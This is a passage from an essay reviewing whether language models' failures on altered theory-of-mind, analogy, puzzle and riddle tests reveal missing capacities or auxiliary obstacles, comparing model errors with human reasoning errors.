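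A deflationist might reply that changing an answer because of a double space is itself a robustness failure, and a worse one than Ullman was looking for, since nobody who understood Sam's situation would be swayed by a space. That is right, but a double space might just as easily change a model's answer about arithmetic or geography. The failure is therefore evidence that the model is unreliable in general, but only weak evidence about its theory of mind in particular.

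### Larger tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Shapira and colleagues built a set of 183 questions by applying Ullman's variations to many of Kosinski's stories and adding stories in which the label is accurate. A March 2023 version of GPT-4 was right 97.5 percent of the time on the original transfer stories. It scored 83.3 percent when someone had told the character about the move, and 68.8 percent when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It scored zero when the containers were transparent, or when the object was on them instead of in them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each scored 18.8 percent on the unexpected-contents stories with transparent containers.

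An older model, text-davinci-002, did much better than GPT-4 on some of the altered stories, although it was worse on the originals. It scored 66.7 percent on the transfer stories with transparent containers and 71.4 percent on those with the object on top. It may have tended to name the object's real location without considering what anyone believes, which gives the right answer in most of the altered stories because the character's belief is true. Passing an altered story is therefore informative only if the model also passes the original. Shapira and colleagues recommend pairing a hard question with an easy one and giving credit only when the model gets both right. GPT-4 answered 75 percent of all the questions correctly, but under a similar standard, which required every answer about a story to be right, it passed only 57 percent of the stories.

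Each category had fewer than 20 questions on average, and Shapira and colleagues scored only the first answer to each question, though they report that regenerating the answers gave similar results. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, checked the result for transparent containers more thoroughly. They collected 20 answers to each of 14 stories from both models. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, high enough for the answers to vary. GPT-3.5 was right 22 percent of the time and a June 2023 version of GPT-4 was right 20 percent of the time.

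Guessing between the two foods would be right about half the time. The models did far worse, which suggests that they tended to choose the food on the label and were not just confused. One story raised GPT-4's average. It was right all 20 times on that story and only about 14 percent of the time on the other 13. Pi and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which inference the models were missing, and GPT-4 was right about 90 percent of the time once the story stated that the character recognised what was inside.

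This shows that the two models had a stable tendency to give the wrong answer about transparent containers. Whether that counts against their having theory of mind depends on how people do on the same kind of test. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave variations like Ullman's to 757 people as well as to GPT models. The models did badly, but people also failed on half of the variations. Pi and colleagues mention that people found the transparent container in the unexpected-contents task hard. Ullman's most famous "trivial" alteration is therefore not trivial for everyone, and GPT-4's 20 percent is weaker evidence than it seemed. However, people passed the other half, and some of those variations may well distinguish people from the models of 2023.

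### The 2026 retest

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (January 2026) repeated Ullman's experiment with newer models. Most were reasoning models, which developers train to write out a chain of thought before answering. Ullman's stories had been public for three years and might have been in the training data, so the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles. For example, a see-through shoe box full of toys replaced Sam's popcorn, and a flower replaced the cat.

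They tested GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and a model they list only as Claude, which they ran both with and without reasoning. Each variation had two questions. A model earned a full mark for a right answer with sound reasoning, and half a mark if its reasoning came close or if it corrected itself when asked to explain. Every score in their table is 0, 0.5 or 1, as we would expect if they graded one answer to each question. They give no scores for variation 2D, which is about the person who moved the object.

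| Model | Five other variations (out of 10) | 2A, transparent containers (out of 2) | 2B, "on" instead of "in" (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The models with reasoning answered correctly when the test involved a transparent shoe box, a trusted friend, a phone call or a misleading label that the character had written himself, and they got full marks on the standard Sally-Anne task. Without reasoning, Claude earned only half marks on six of the ten questions in the first column. In one of these, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes". Claude said Jake would believe the box held shoes because the label would override his memory, but it reversed its answer when the researchers asked why. Someone using the robustness strategy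 would probably count the first reply as a failure, so the half-mark rule makes this model look somewhat better than a stricter test would.

The zeros for 2A and 2B are the most striking result, but the stories don't clearly support the answer key. In 2A, Adu puts a flower in a transparent plastic bag of water and goes to school. Lin moves it to an aquarium and leaves. Adu comes back and enters the room, not knowing what happened while he was away. The models had to say where he will look for the flower and where he thinks it is. The answer key gives the aquarium for both, on the grounds that he can see the flower as soon as he walks in.

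The story never says that he sees it or looks around. Until he does, he presumably still thinks the flower is in the bag. The last sentence emphasizes his ignorance, and the question about where he "will look for" the flower suggests that he hasn't found it yet, so a reader could reasonably answer "the bag". Variation 2B, in which Lin moves the flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, omits the same information. De Haan and colleagues left out the sentence in Ullman's version of 2B that says John looks around the room.

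This may also explain why the same models passed 1A, where Jake finds the see-through box and reads its label, so he must be looking at it. De Haan and colleagues prefer the explanation that 2A and 2B require picturing the scene, which people do so easily that they forget it is a skill. Adding a sentence saying that Adu looks around would be a simple way to decide between the explanations. If the models still predicted that he would go to the bag, it would be much harder to blame the wording. GPT-3.5 still made the mistake when Ullman stated that John looked carefully around the room, but GPT-5 might not.

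Claude's reasoning on 2B gives the deflationist some support. Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu will look on the chest, where he left the flower. A model that had matched the story to a familiar type, without noticing that the flower was now in plain view, would write much the same, but so would a person who had noticed that the story doesn't mention Adu looking. De Haan and colleagues marked this answer wrong, but they did not test any people, so we don't know how many would give it.

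Some of the deductions elsewhere are questionable too. GPT-5's only zero outside 2A and 2B was on a question about which way Jake will turn when he is driving to Leiden and can't read the road sign. Nothing in the story determines the answer. DeepSeek R1 lost half a mark on a true-or-false question about whether Jake is delighted to find the box. It had reasoned that he shouldn't be, since he believed his friend about the toys, but that the text explicitly described him as delighted.

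In October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues still described leading models as matching people on many theory-of-mind tests but brittle when the tests are changed in simple ways. The retest is weak evidence of that brittleness, because its clearest failures depend on a disputed answer key. It is better evidence that reasoning models could pass most of the variations that GPT-3.5 had failed.

### What it takes to establish a failure

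A tester who looks for a single wrong answer can easily find one. If a model answers each altered story correctly 80 percent of the time, a tester who tries eight alterations once each has an 83 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, and could publish that failure as a counterexample. Repeated sampling, which Pi and colleagues used, guards against this. It helps less at temperature zero, the setting de Haan and colleagues used where they could, because the model will mostly repeat itself, so a tester needs more stories instead.

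*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that avoids most of the problems above. It has 12 transfer scenarios, each in 16 versions, for 192 passages in total. In half the versions the first character is away when the object moves, and in the other half he is there. This makes the answer key much harder to dispute, because the right answer doesn't depend on whether he noticed a glass chest. A model that always names the object's real location will be right exactly half the time. The versions also differ in which place the passage mentions first, and in whether the last sentence is about where the character thinks the object is or where he looks for it.

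The study tested 41 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen families. In 14 of them, the character's presence or absence made a statistically reliable difference to the probabilities, always in the right direction. The average accuracy was 56.4 percent, and the best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5 percent. Accuracy tended to rise by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. In an earlier study, 613 people were given one of the same passages each, and they were right 82.7 percent of the time.

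All 41 models therefore did worse than people on the same material. But the models are small, and none is a leading closed model like GPT-5, so the result doesn't show how the chatbots that most people use would do. People also made mistakes. About one in six gave a wrong answer, counting true-belief and false-belief passages together. If a model scored 80 percent on these passages, a critic who compared it with a perfect reader would report a failure, even though it did almost as well as people.

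Trott and colleagues also found that the wording of the question affects both people and models. Both were more likely to name the object's original place when the sentence said where the character "thinks" it is than when it said where he "looks" for it. Ullman's figures fit this pattern. In all four of his cat stories, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer a higher probability after "thinks" than after "will look". For Mark, the figures were 99 and 54 percent, so a tester would have reported an overwhelming failure using only the first phrasing or a near tie using only the second. Since people show the same effect, a model that is somewhat more accurate with one phrasing than the other does not differ from people in this respect.

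People don't always outperform models on false-belief tasks. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models can plan and act to cause others to hold particular beliefs. The differences it reports imply that GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 percent of the false-belief tasks and people on about 55 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at around 48 percent, was not reliably different from people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on about a third. Without the human score, someone might have taken Claude's 48 percent as proof that it lacked the ability. The tasks did not use Ullman's stories, so the results don't show how GPT-5 would handle his transparent-bag version.

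Even a failure that survives all these checks shows only that the model failed the task. Hu, Sosa and Ullman allow that stories written to trip a model up may test general reasoning as well as theory of mind, which is notable because Ullman wrote the original ones. The shortfall that Trott and colleagues measured is well supported, but for the best models it is only eight points, on passages that people often get wrong. The scores of zero in the 2026 retest are much more dramatic, but they come from two stories that leave out whether Adu ever looked.

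## Does a failure show that the capacity is missing, or that something blocked it?

Suppose a model fails a fair test of theory of mind under every wording the testers can think of. Someone using the robustness strategy will conclude that the model probably lacks theory of mind. The main rival explanation is that the model has the capacity but an auxiliary factor blocked it.

Psychologists who study animals take seriously the possibility that an animal has a capacity but fails a test of it for some other reason. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a mark on an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether it tries to remove it. An animal that ignores the mark may not recognise itself, or it may recognise itself and not mind the mark. Millière and Rathkopf, who use this example, call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a failed test always indicates a missing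 capacity.

Millière and Rathkopf suggest using causes to decide which factors are auxiliary. If a failure comes from parts of the system that contribute nothing when it succeeds, the obstacle was auxiliary. A student's nerves, for example, are not part of what enables them to add. On this view, we can't tell just by reading a question which of its demands are trivial, because something people do without noticing may be hard for a model. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models: extra demands in the task, limits on computation, and interference from another mechanism.

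### Extra demands in the task

A young child can tell that "Rachelle had bought that chairs" is wrong without knowing what "grammatical" means. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) looked for a similar gap between sensitivity to grammar and the ability to answer questions about it in 13 open-weight models. They used pairs of sentences that differed in one detail, such as "chair" and "chairs", only one of which was grammatical. In one test, they showed a model both sentences and asked for the number of the more grammatical one. In the other, they only checked whether the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

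The models generally did better when Hu and Frank compared probabilities than when the models had to answer the question. Models from two of the five families, Pythia and OLMo, scored close to chance on the question, so a tester who only asked it might have concluded that these models knew no grammar. Hu and Frank distinguish an extra demand from ordinary difficulty. Larger numbers make a sum harder, whereas putting the sum into a story about apples adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic.

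Comparing probabilities may be too generous a test of grammatical knowledge. A model could assign a higher probability to "that chair" than to "that chairs" because the first phrase is more common, and a deflationist might not count that as knowing grammar. Hu and Frank use many kinds of grammatical contrast, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

They mainly found that the gap between the two tests tended to be larger in smaller models, just as extra demands hinder younger children more than older ones. The trend was similar when models had to predict the last word of a passage or complete patterns of digits. The largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and none of the models had any posttraining. If extra demands matter less as models improve, they are less likely to explain a failure by a leading chatbot today than one by a small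 model from 2023.

Unequal test conditions can make a task harder for only one side of a comparison. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which Lakretz and colleagues compared people with language models on sentences that have clauses nested inside each other. In "The actors whom the critic that the editors trust admires are late", for example, "are" has to agree with "actors" despite the two nouns in between. People did better than the models, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no preparation. When Lampinen repeated the comparison with a few examples in the models' prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. A few examples could hardly have taught the models English grammar, so the models probably had the capacity already and had lacked information about what the test required.

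### Limits on computation and input

A standard language model does a fixed amount of computing for each token it produces. If it has to answer at once, it may not have enough steps, like a student who can do a sum on paper but not in their head. Writing out a chain of thought gives it more steps.

Geiping and colleagues built a model that can take extra steps without writing anything, by repeating part of its internal processing as many times as the tester chooses before it produces a word. Millière and Rathkopf describe a test in which the model had to complete a sentence about someone who wanted to fit glow sticks into jars. The person needed roomier jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what it was. The model favoured "jars" after only a few repetitions, but with more it came to favour the correct answer, "glow sticks".

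The model had the same weights and the same sentence each time, and nobody gave it a hint. One sentence with two possible answers would prove little, because a model switching between them at random could also end up on the right one. But the model's scores on whole sets of reasoning problems also rose with more repetitions. It would be odd to say that the model had no idea which object was too big and acquired one a moment later.

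Many tests leave open the possibility that something blocked the capacity. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without extended reasoning switched on, and concludes that models respond to how a problem looks rather than what it requires. That may be right, but the experiment can't rule out that the same models would have succeeded if they had been able to work through the problems before answering.

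A model can also fail because it lacks information about the question itself. Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". A model receives text as tokens, so it may get "strawberry" as two or three chunks without the individual letters, much as someone who hears a word isn't shown its spelling. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) listed counting the characters in a word among the simple problems on which leading models still made mistakes.

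A model can still learn how each token is spelled and write the word out before it counts the letters. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3 percent of the time without reasoning and 99.3 percent with a high level of reasoning. The two Claude models were right every time in both conditions. A wrong count was therefore never good evidence that a model couldn't count, and newer models seldom make the mistake if they can reason first.

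### Interference from memorised answers

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so on a twelve-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on sums like this and held others back to test it. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, the network first memorised answers to the sums it had seen. It then formed a circuit, a group of connected parts that carry out one computation, which could also solve the other sums. But the network still got many of those wrong for a while, because the memorised answers interfered. Its test score recovered fully only after further training had removed them.

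The network already had a circuit for adding, so an observer who saw only its answers would have been wrong to say that it could not add, or at least would have put the claim much too strongly. The observer would have been at least partly right that the network had memorised its sums. This is a problem for the third step of the robustness strategy, because memory can be the best explanation of a model's successes even when the model also has the capacity.

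*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in networks that had to continue abstract sequences. Those trained with a small vocabulary and few rules first relied on simple statistics and only later developed a mechanism that worked with symbols.

We know much less about how often interference explains the mistakes of a finished chatbot. Zhong and colleagues found that even a fully trained network can contain several circuits for modular addition, and Millière and Rathkopf infer that a worse circuit could interfere with a better one. But these networks are small and do only one task. One guess is that GPT-3.5 had a general way of tracking beliefs that was overridden by a pattern memorised from Sally-Anne stories, but its answers alone can't confirm this.

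### When should we accept an excuse?

A deflationist can object that any failure can be explained away. If a model fails on a simple question, perhaps it needed more steps, and if it fails with more steps, perhaps a memorised answer interfered. Competence means what a system could do under ideal conditions, so someone who counts conditions as ideal only when the model succeeds will never have to admit that it lacks a capacity.

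The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to every excuse. An excuse is worth taking seriously if we can use it to predict which change will restore success, and if that change doesn't supply the answer. A student who blames nerves should do better in a quiet room with no time limit, but larger print shouldn't help. If so, the tutor has a reason to believe the student, but not if the student improves only when someone whispers the answers.

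Geiping's model meets this standard, because extra repetitions contain no information about glow sticks. Other cases need a control. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, split tasks about images and videos into steps and told 12 leading models the right answers to the earlier steps. On tasks that mainly required reasoning, the average score rose from 41 to 72 percent. But wrong answers to the earlier steps also improved the scores of 10 of the 12 models on these tasks, so part of the benefit may have come from seeing how to break the problem down. The rise therefore doesn't by itself show that the models could reason well but had misjudged what they saw.

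The same experiment shows that a suspected obstacle does not always explain a failure. On tasks about space and time, the models still made more than 70 percent of their original errors when given the right answers to the earlier steps, so mistakes in those steps were not the main cause.

### The transparent container again

Pi and colleagues used a method called SCALPEL to find out why GPT-4 did badly on false-belief stories with transparent containers. They added a different missing inference to each version of a story and compared the results. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted. The model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam, and the right answer is ice cream because she can see it.

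| What the story states | GPT-3.5 (% right) | GPT-4 (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22.1 | 20.4 |
| It is "see-through" | 18.6 | 20.0 |
| It is transparent and anyone can see inside | 18.9 | 20.4 |
| She looks carefully at it, then reads the label | 32.9 | 36.1 |
| She reads the label, then looks at it | 37.1 | 40.4 |
| She reads the label, looks at it and recognises what is inside | 54.3 | 89.6 |
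| Control: she recognises what the label says | not tested | 27.1 |
| Control: she visualises what is inside | not tested | 55.7 |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. Stating that Anna looks at the container roughly doubled GPT-4's score, but it still scored below chance. GPT-4 did well only when the story added that she recognises what is inside.

The controls test two other explanations of the improvement. The added sentence might have helped by putting more words between the label and the question, making the model less likely to repeat the label. But a sentence of the same length about recognising what the label says raised GPT-4's score only to 27.1 percent. Any reference to Anna's mind might also have helped. Stating that she visualises the contents raised the score to 55.7 percent, so this may explain some of the improvement but not all of it. That control is slightly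 flawed, because someone who looks at a container and visualises what is inside presumably knows what it is. Pi and colleagues devised both controls after seeing their main results and did not preregister them.

GPT-3.5 reached only 54.3 percent with the sentence about recognition, which is close to guessing, so it must have had another difficulty. OpenAI had retired that version before Pi and colleagues could run the controls on it.

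The experiment meets the first half of the standard for a respectable excuse, since it identified a specific change that restored GPT-4's success and several that did not, but it is doubtful that it meets the second half. The story already states that the container is full of ice cream, so once it adds that Anna recognises this, the model no longer has to work out what she believes. It only has to infer that someone delighted to find ice cream probably loves it. GPT-4 still deserves some credit, because it also had to disregard the label, which had misled it in about four out of five answers.

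The missing inference may itself be part of theory of mind. Telling GPT-4 that people can see through clear plastic did not help, but telling it that someone who looks at ice cream will realise it is ice cream helped a great deal. GPT-4's difficulty therefore seems to have been with connecting what people see to what they believe. Pi and colleagues say that such inferences are arguably crucial parts of theory of mind.

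An inflationist could reply that GPT-4 was good at the rest of the task, since it could use a belief to work out what someone likes once the story had made the belief clear. That is a reason not to say that it had no theory of mind at all. But the experiment seems more likely to have found a gap in the capacity than an obstacle outside it. Pi and colleagues similarly think that the models do something more sophisticated than matching patterns, but less robust than what people do.

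### Analogies or counting?

A longer dispute concerns analogies between strings of letters. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that GPT-3 matched or surpassed people on most of the analogy problems in the study.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) proposed checking results like this one with counterfactual tasks, each of which requires the same reasoning as a familiar task but changes one of its usual assumptions. A model with a general procedure should therefore do about equally well on both versions.

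Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, told people and models to solve problems using an invented alphabet, which either had some of the ordinary letters in a new order or consisted of symbols. On the simplest problems, people were right 75 percent of the time across all the alphabets, compared with 49 percent for GPT-3 and 45 percent for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did much worse with unfamiliar ones. On the hardest problems, both people and models did badly, and the alphabet mattered little.

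In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the models' real difficulty was counting. They used a shuffled alphabet with the consecutive letters k w b f z t near the start and q a h v g m further on.

Suppose the alphabet is reordered so that m comes two places after v, and t comes two places after f. If q a h v changes to q a h m, then k w b f should change to k w b t. To find this answer, a solver has to count the places from v to m and then count the same number of places on from f.

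Webb and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It often used code for these problems without being told to. In the example above, it looked up the position of each letter, found that 15 had changed to 17, and moved f from position 6 to position 8. With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people.

In the published version of their paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) report that GPT-4 without code was right 21.7 percent of the time. The version that could use code scored 22.5 percent when they told it not to, so the code must have made the difference. Chain-of-thought reasoning helped, but did not bring GPT-4 up to the human level. They also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the invented alphabet. For letters no more than two places apart, it was right 10.8 percent of the time, which is worse than picking a number in that range at random.

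This explanation is better than the one for the transparent container because it predicted that help with counting would restore success. The code also did not include the rule, so GPT-4 still had to work out that the first three letters stay the same and the last one moves. One group of ten problems from the 2024 version supports the explanation especially well. GPT-4 got nine of them wrong after assuming, without running code to check, that the letters were one place apart. It got the other one right after using code to find the distance.

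Lewis and Mitchell reject this explanation. They argue that solving these problems doesn't require knowing that b is the sixth letter in an invented alphabet, only what it means for one letter to come after another, which GPT-4 seemed to know. When they asked it for the next letter in such an alphabet, it was always right, and when they asked for the previous one, it almost always was. They also point out that code helped less with problems that don't turn into familiar number patterns. Webb and colleagues' 2024 figures confirm this. With code, GPT-4 got all 20 problems about repairing a faulty sequence wrong, although 16 of its answers followed another rule that also fitted the example.

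Both groups' measurements can be right because they tested different skills. Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT-4 a letter and asked for its neighbour, while Webb and colleagues gave it two letters and asked for the distance between them. A solver has to find a distance to discover the rule, then step through the alphabet to apply it. GPT-4 may have been good at finding a neighbouring letter but bad at finding the distance between two letters. Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb and colleagues, and add that people can keep track by looking back at the printed alphabet.

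But in many of the problems the letter moves only one place, so the model only has to notice that one letter comes straight after another. That is hardly counting, and it is close to seeing the analogy. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) attributes the failures to retrieval, abstraction and re-representation, which are stages of analogical reasoning itself. Re-representation means recasting a problem so that it is easier to compare with another. Webb and colleagues reply that GPT-4 did this when it turned letters into numbers, and that people also solve strange problems by making them familiar. This is a fair defence of GPT-4 with code, but it doesn't apply to GPT-4 without code, which is the system that Lewis and Mitchell tested.

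Counting can't explain all their results either. In another test, people and models had to fill in the blank in a grid of digits, where the blank is normally at the bottom right. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected anyone's score. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank, however, GPT-4's score fell from 81 to 48 percent, while people's rose from 72 to 77 percent. GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine positions, so it had understood the layout. Someone who thinks GPT-4 has the capacity needs a different explanation here, perhaps that a model trained to continue text is better at filling a gap at the end than one in the middle. If so, GPT-4's score should recover if it can rearrange the grid before answering. Lewis and Mitchell used only simple prompts without a chain of thought, so their results don't show whether it would.

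*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026), which compares models with children and adults, still describes the evidence as conflicting on whether models can carry analogies over to new domains.

### Puzzles with too many moves

Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple started a similar argument in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small towers but failed completely above a certain size. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' ability to reason.

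A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 discs take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767. The models had to list every move. In a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen argued that they had reached their output limits, and that some had written that they were cutting the list short. When he asked instead for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, the models could write one. He also pointed out that the models had lost marks for failing to solve some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles that had no solution.

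The output limit is a convincing excuse for failing with 15 discs but not with 10. Listing the 1,023 moves for 10 discs might take 10,000 tokens, and Apple allowed 64,000. The models also began to reason less as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left.

Lawsen's repair also changes what the test measures. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks, so a model could recall one without being able to work through the puzzle. Apple's researchers had given models the algorithm, which hardly helped. The models may therefore have struggled to carry out a long plan without a slip, since a model that solves half of its 10-disc puzzles must get about 99.93 percent of its moves right. A critic who counts such accuracy as part of reasoning can still say that the models lacked part of reasoning, though not the ability to find a solution.

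### Looking inside the model

Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure is to examine the model's internal workings. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined how Llama3-70B follows simple abstract rules such as ABA, where the third word repeats the first ("cat, tree, cat"), and ABB, where it repeats the second ("cat, tree, tree"). They found that the model does this in three stages. Early parts of the network convert words into variables like A and B, middle parts work out which variable comes next, and late parts fetch the word that the variable stands for.

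Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, looked for the same circuit in smaller models that were getting the answers wrong. Gemma 2-2B completed an ABA pattern correctly 17 percent of the time after one example and 99 percent of the time after ten. The circuit was already detectable after one example, with largely the same parts, but it had a much weaker effect on the answer. When Wessel copied the activity of those parts from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one, accuracy rose from 17 to 88 percent.

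The copied activity might have contained the answer. Copying only the parts that fetch the word raised accuracy to 67 percent, so a copied answer may account for some of the improvement. But Wessel also copied only the middle stage, using ten examples made of entirely different words. In Llama 3.1-8B, this worked as well as using examples with matching words, so the activity must have carried the rule and not a particular word. In Gemma, it had about two thirds of the effect of matching words, and in Qwen 3-4B about half.

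Wessel's results are strong evidence that the models had the machinery for applying the rule even while they mostly failed to apply it. They are weaker evidence that the models could work out the rule from one example, because the copied activity came from a prompt with ten examples, which made the rule obvious. The sentence about Anna recognising the ice cream raised the same problem, since in both cases the repair supplied a step that may be part of the capacity.

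The difficulty is plainer in Wessel's tests with no examples. Two words alone don't show whether the third should repeat the first or the second, so a wrong answer isn't a failure of reasoning. Copying activity from ten examples into the model raised its accuracy on ABA from 1 to 56 percent, in effect by supplying the rule the experimenter had in mind.

Researchers can also find a circuit that a model hardly uses. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, and using it helps cause robust behaviour. A map of Toronto contains the street layout even if its owner uses it only to soak up spilled milk, but it doesn't guide the owner anywhere. Wessel's experiments did more than detect information, because changing the activity changed the answers.

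Yetman doesn't think a representation has to lead to success. Someone who always holds a map the wrong way round will keep getting lost, but still has a map. GPT-4 might likewise have represented what Anna could see and consistently misused that representation. To find out, researchers would have to look for an internal state that tracked what she could see, and test whether altering it changed the answer. If they found such a state and altering it did change the answer, that would support the view that something had blocked GPT-4's theory of mind. Otherwise the result would support the deflationist, unless the researchers had looked in the wrong place.

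## Do people fail in similar ways, and does that weaken the argument?

People regularly fail tests of capacities that everyone agrees they have. If a model fails in similar ways, it is not obvious why only its failures should count as evidence that the capacity is missing. Grzankowski and colleagues use this comparison to urge caution about the robustness strategy, citing the conjunction fallacy as one example.

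The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of thinking that A and B together are more probable than B alone. This is impossible, because B is true whenever A and B are both true. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about social justice at university. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and an active feminist. Eighty-five percent of the students chose the second answer.

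The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. To check, Tversky and Kahneman had another group rate each statement's probability on a nine-point scale, which gives people less reason to read the phrase that way. Still, 82 percent rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. Even when the first statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, 57 percent made the mistake.

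Grzankowski and colleagues point out that nobody takes this to show that people are incapable of judging such probabilities. The usual explanation is that people use a shortcut, here judging how well each description fits Linda. The failures did lower Tversky and Kahneman's opinion of human reasoning, though they did not deny that people can reason about probability. They found that students without statistical training generally accepted the rule in the abstract but did not treat it as decisive, and they argued that fully understanding a rule includes knowing when it overrides a conflicting impression.

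### The four cards

Changing the topic of a problem can also change whether people solve it. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, a person has to turn over D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break it. Most people choose D, but many more choose 3 than 7. Mathematicians do badly too. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) mentions a study in which their accuracy was below 50 percent.

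In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine they were police officers in a bar, enforcing a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 21. According to the science magazine Nautilus, 75 percent solved this version. The logic is the same as before, since an officer has to check the beer drinker's age and the teenager's drink.

If we applied the robustness strategy to people, their failure with letters and numbers would count against their ability to reason about rules of this form, although most of them can do it when the rule is set in a bar. Some psychologists have suggested that the bar version draws on an evolved mechanism for social reasoning, which would make the capacity much narrower than general logic. So psychologists sometimes use human failures to work out which capacity people have, rather than excusing them.

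### False memories and the Moses illusion

Grzankowski and colleagues also draw two parallels between human and model errors, one of which concerns false memory. People study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "tired", "dream" and "wake", and many later feel sure that they saw "sleep", which was not on the list. The dominant explanation is that each word activates related words in memory. Chatbots sometimes make false but plausible statements that fit the topic, and Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that something like association may cause some of these too. They add that in both cases the error does not show that other forms of reasoning are absent.

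This parallel is loose because the people are trying to remember a list they have just studied, whereas a model that invents a book title usually has not been asked to recall anything from the conversation. The closest equivalent would be to give a model the same lists, but unlike the people, it could still access the words.

The other parallel is the Moses illusion. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", people readily answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Early or smaller models often gave the same answer. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested similar questions, such as which artist designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid (the church is in Barcelona), and found that a version of GPT-3 missed the error 72 percent of the time.

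Two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons, so a better test of a shared cause is whether the same changes make the mistake more or less likely. People are more likely to notice an error if a question calls Snoopy a mouse than if it calls him a cat, because Snoopy is a dog and cats are more like dogs than mice are. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) tested ChatGPT on such questions. ChatGPT reported no errors when the questions were correct and some when they contained a close substitute like "cat", so it did not overlook every mistake.

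*Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) found less resemblance between models and people. Language illusions are sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sound fine until you try to work out what they mean. The study tested four models on three kinds of illusion, and none was consistently fooled in the way people are. These were older models, but the results show that a system trained on human text doesn't automatically acquire every human weakness.

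### Altered riddles

Grzankowski and colleagues compare the Moses illusion to language models' errors on altered versions of a well-known riddle. In the original, a father and son are in a car crash, and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have still given this answer when the mother died in the crash, or when the riddle emphasised that the surgeon was a man.

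They think the question triggers a learned answer too quickly, as the Moses question does. They concede that people may be less vulnerable to this riddle, but they give no figures. *The Riddle Riddle* compares people and models on the same questions, although the surgeon riddle is not among them. It uses 30 riddles and an altered version of each with no trick. In one riddle, two fathers and two sons go fishing, catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish and still have one each, so there must be four people.

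The researchers asked nine models each question ten times. They also tested 100 people, who each answered three original riddles and three altered ones.

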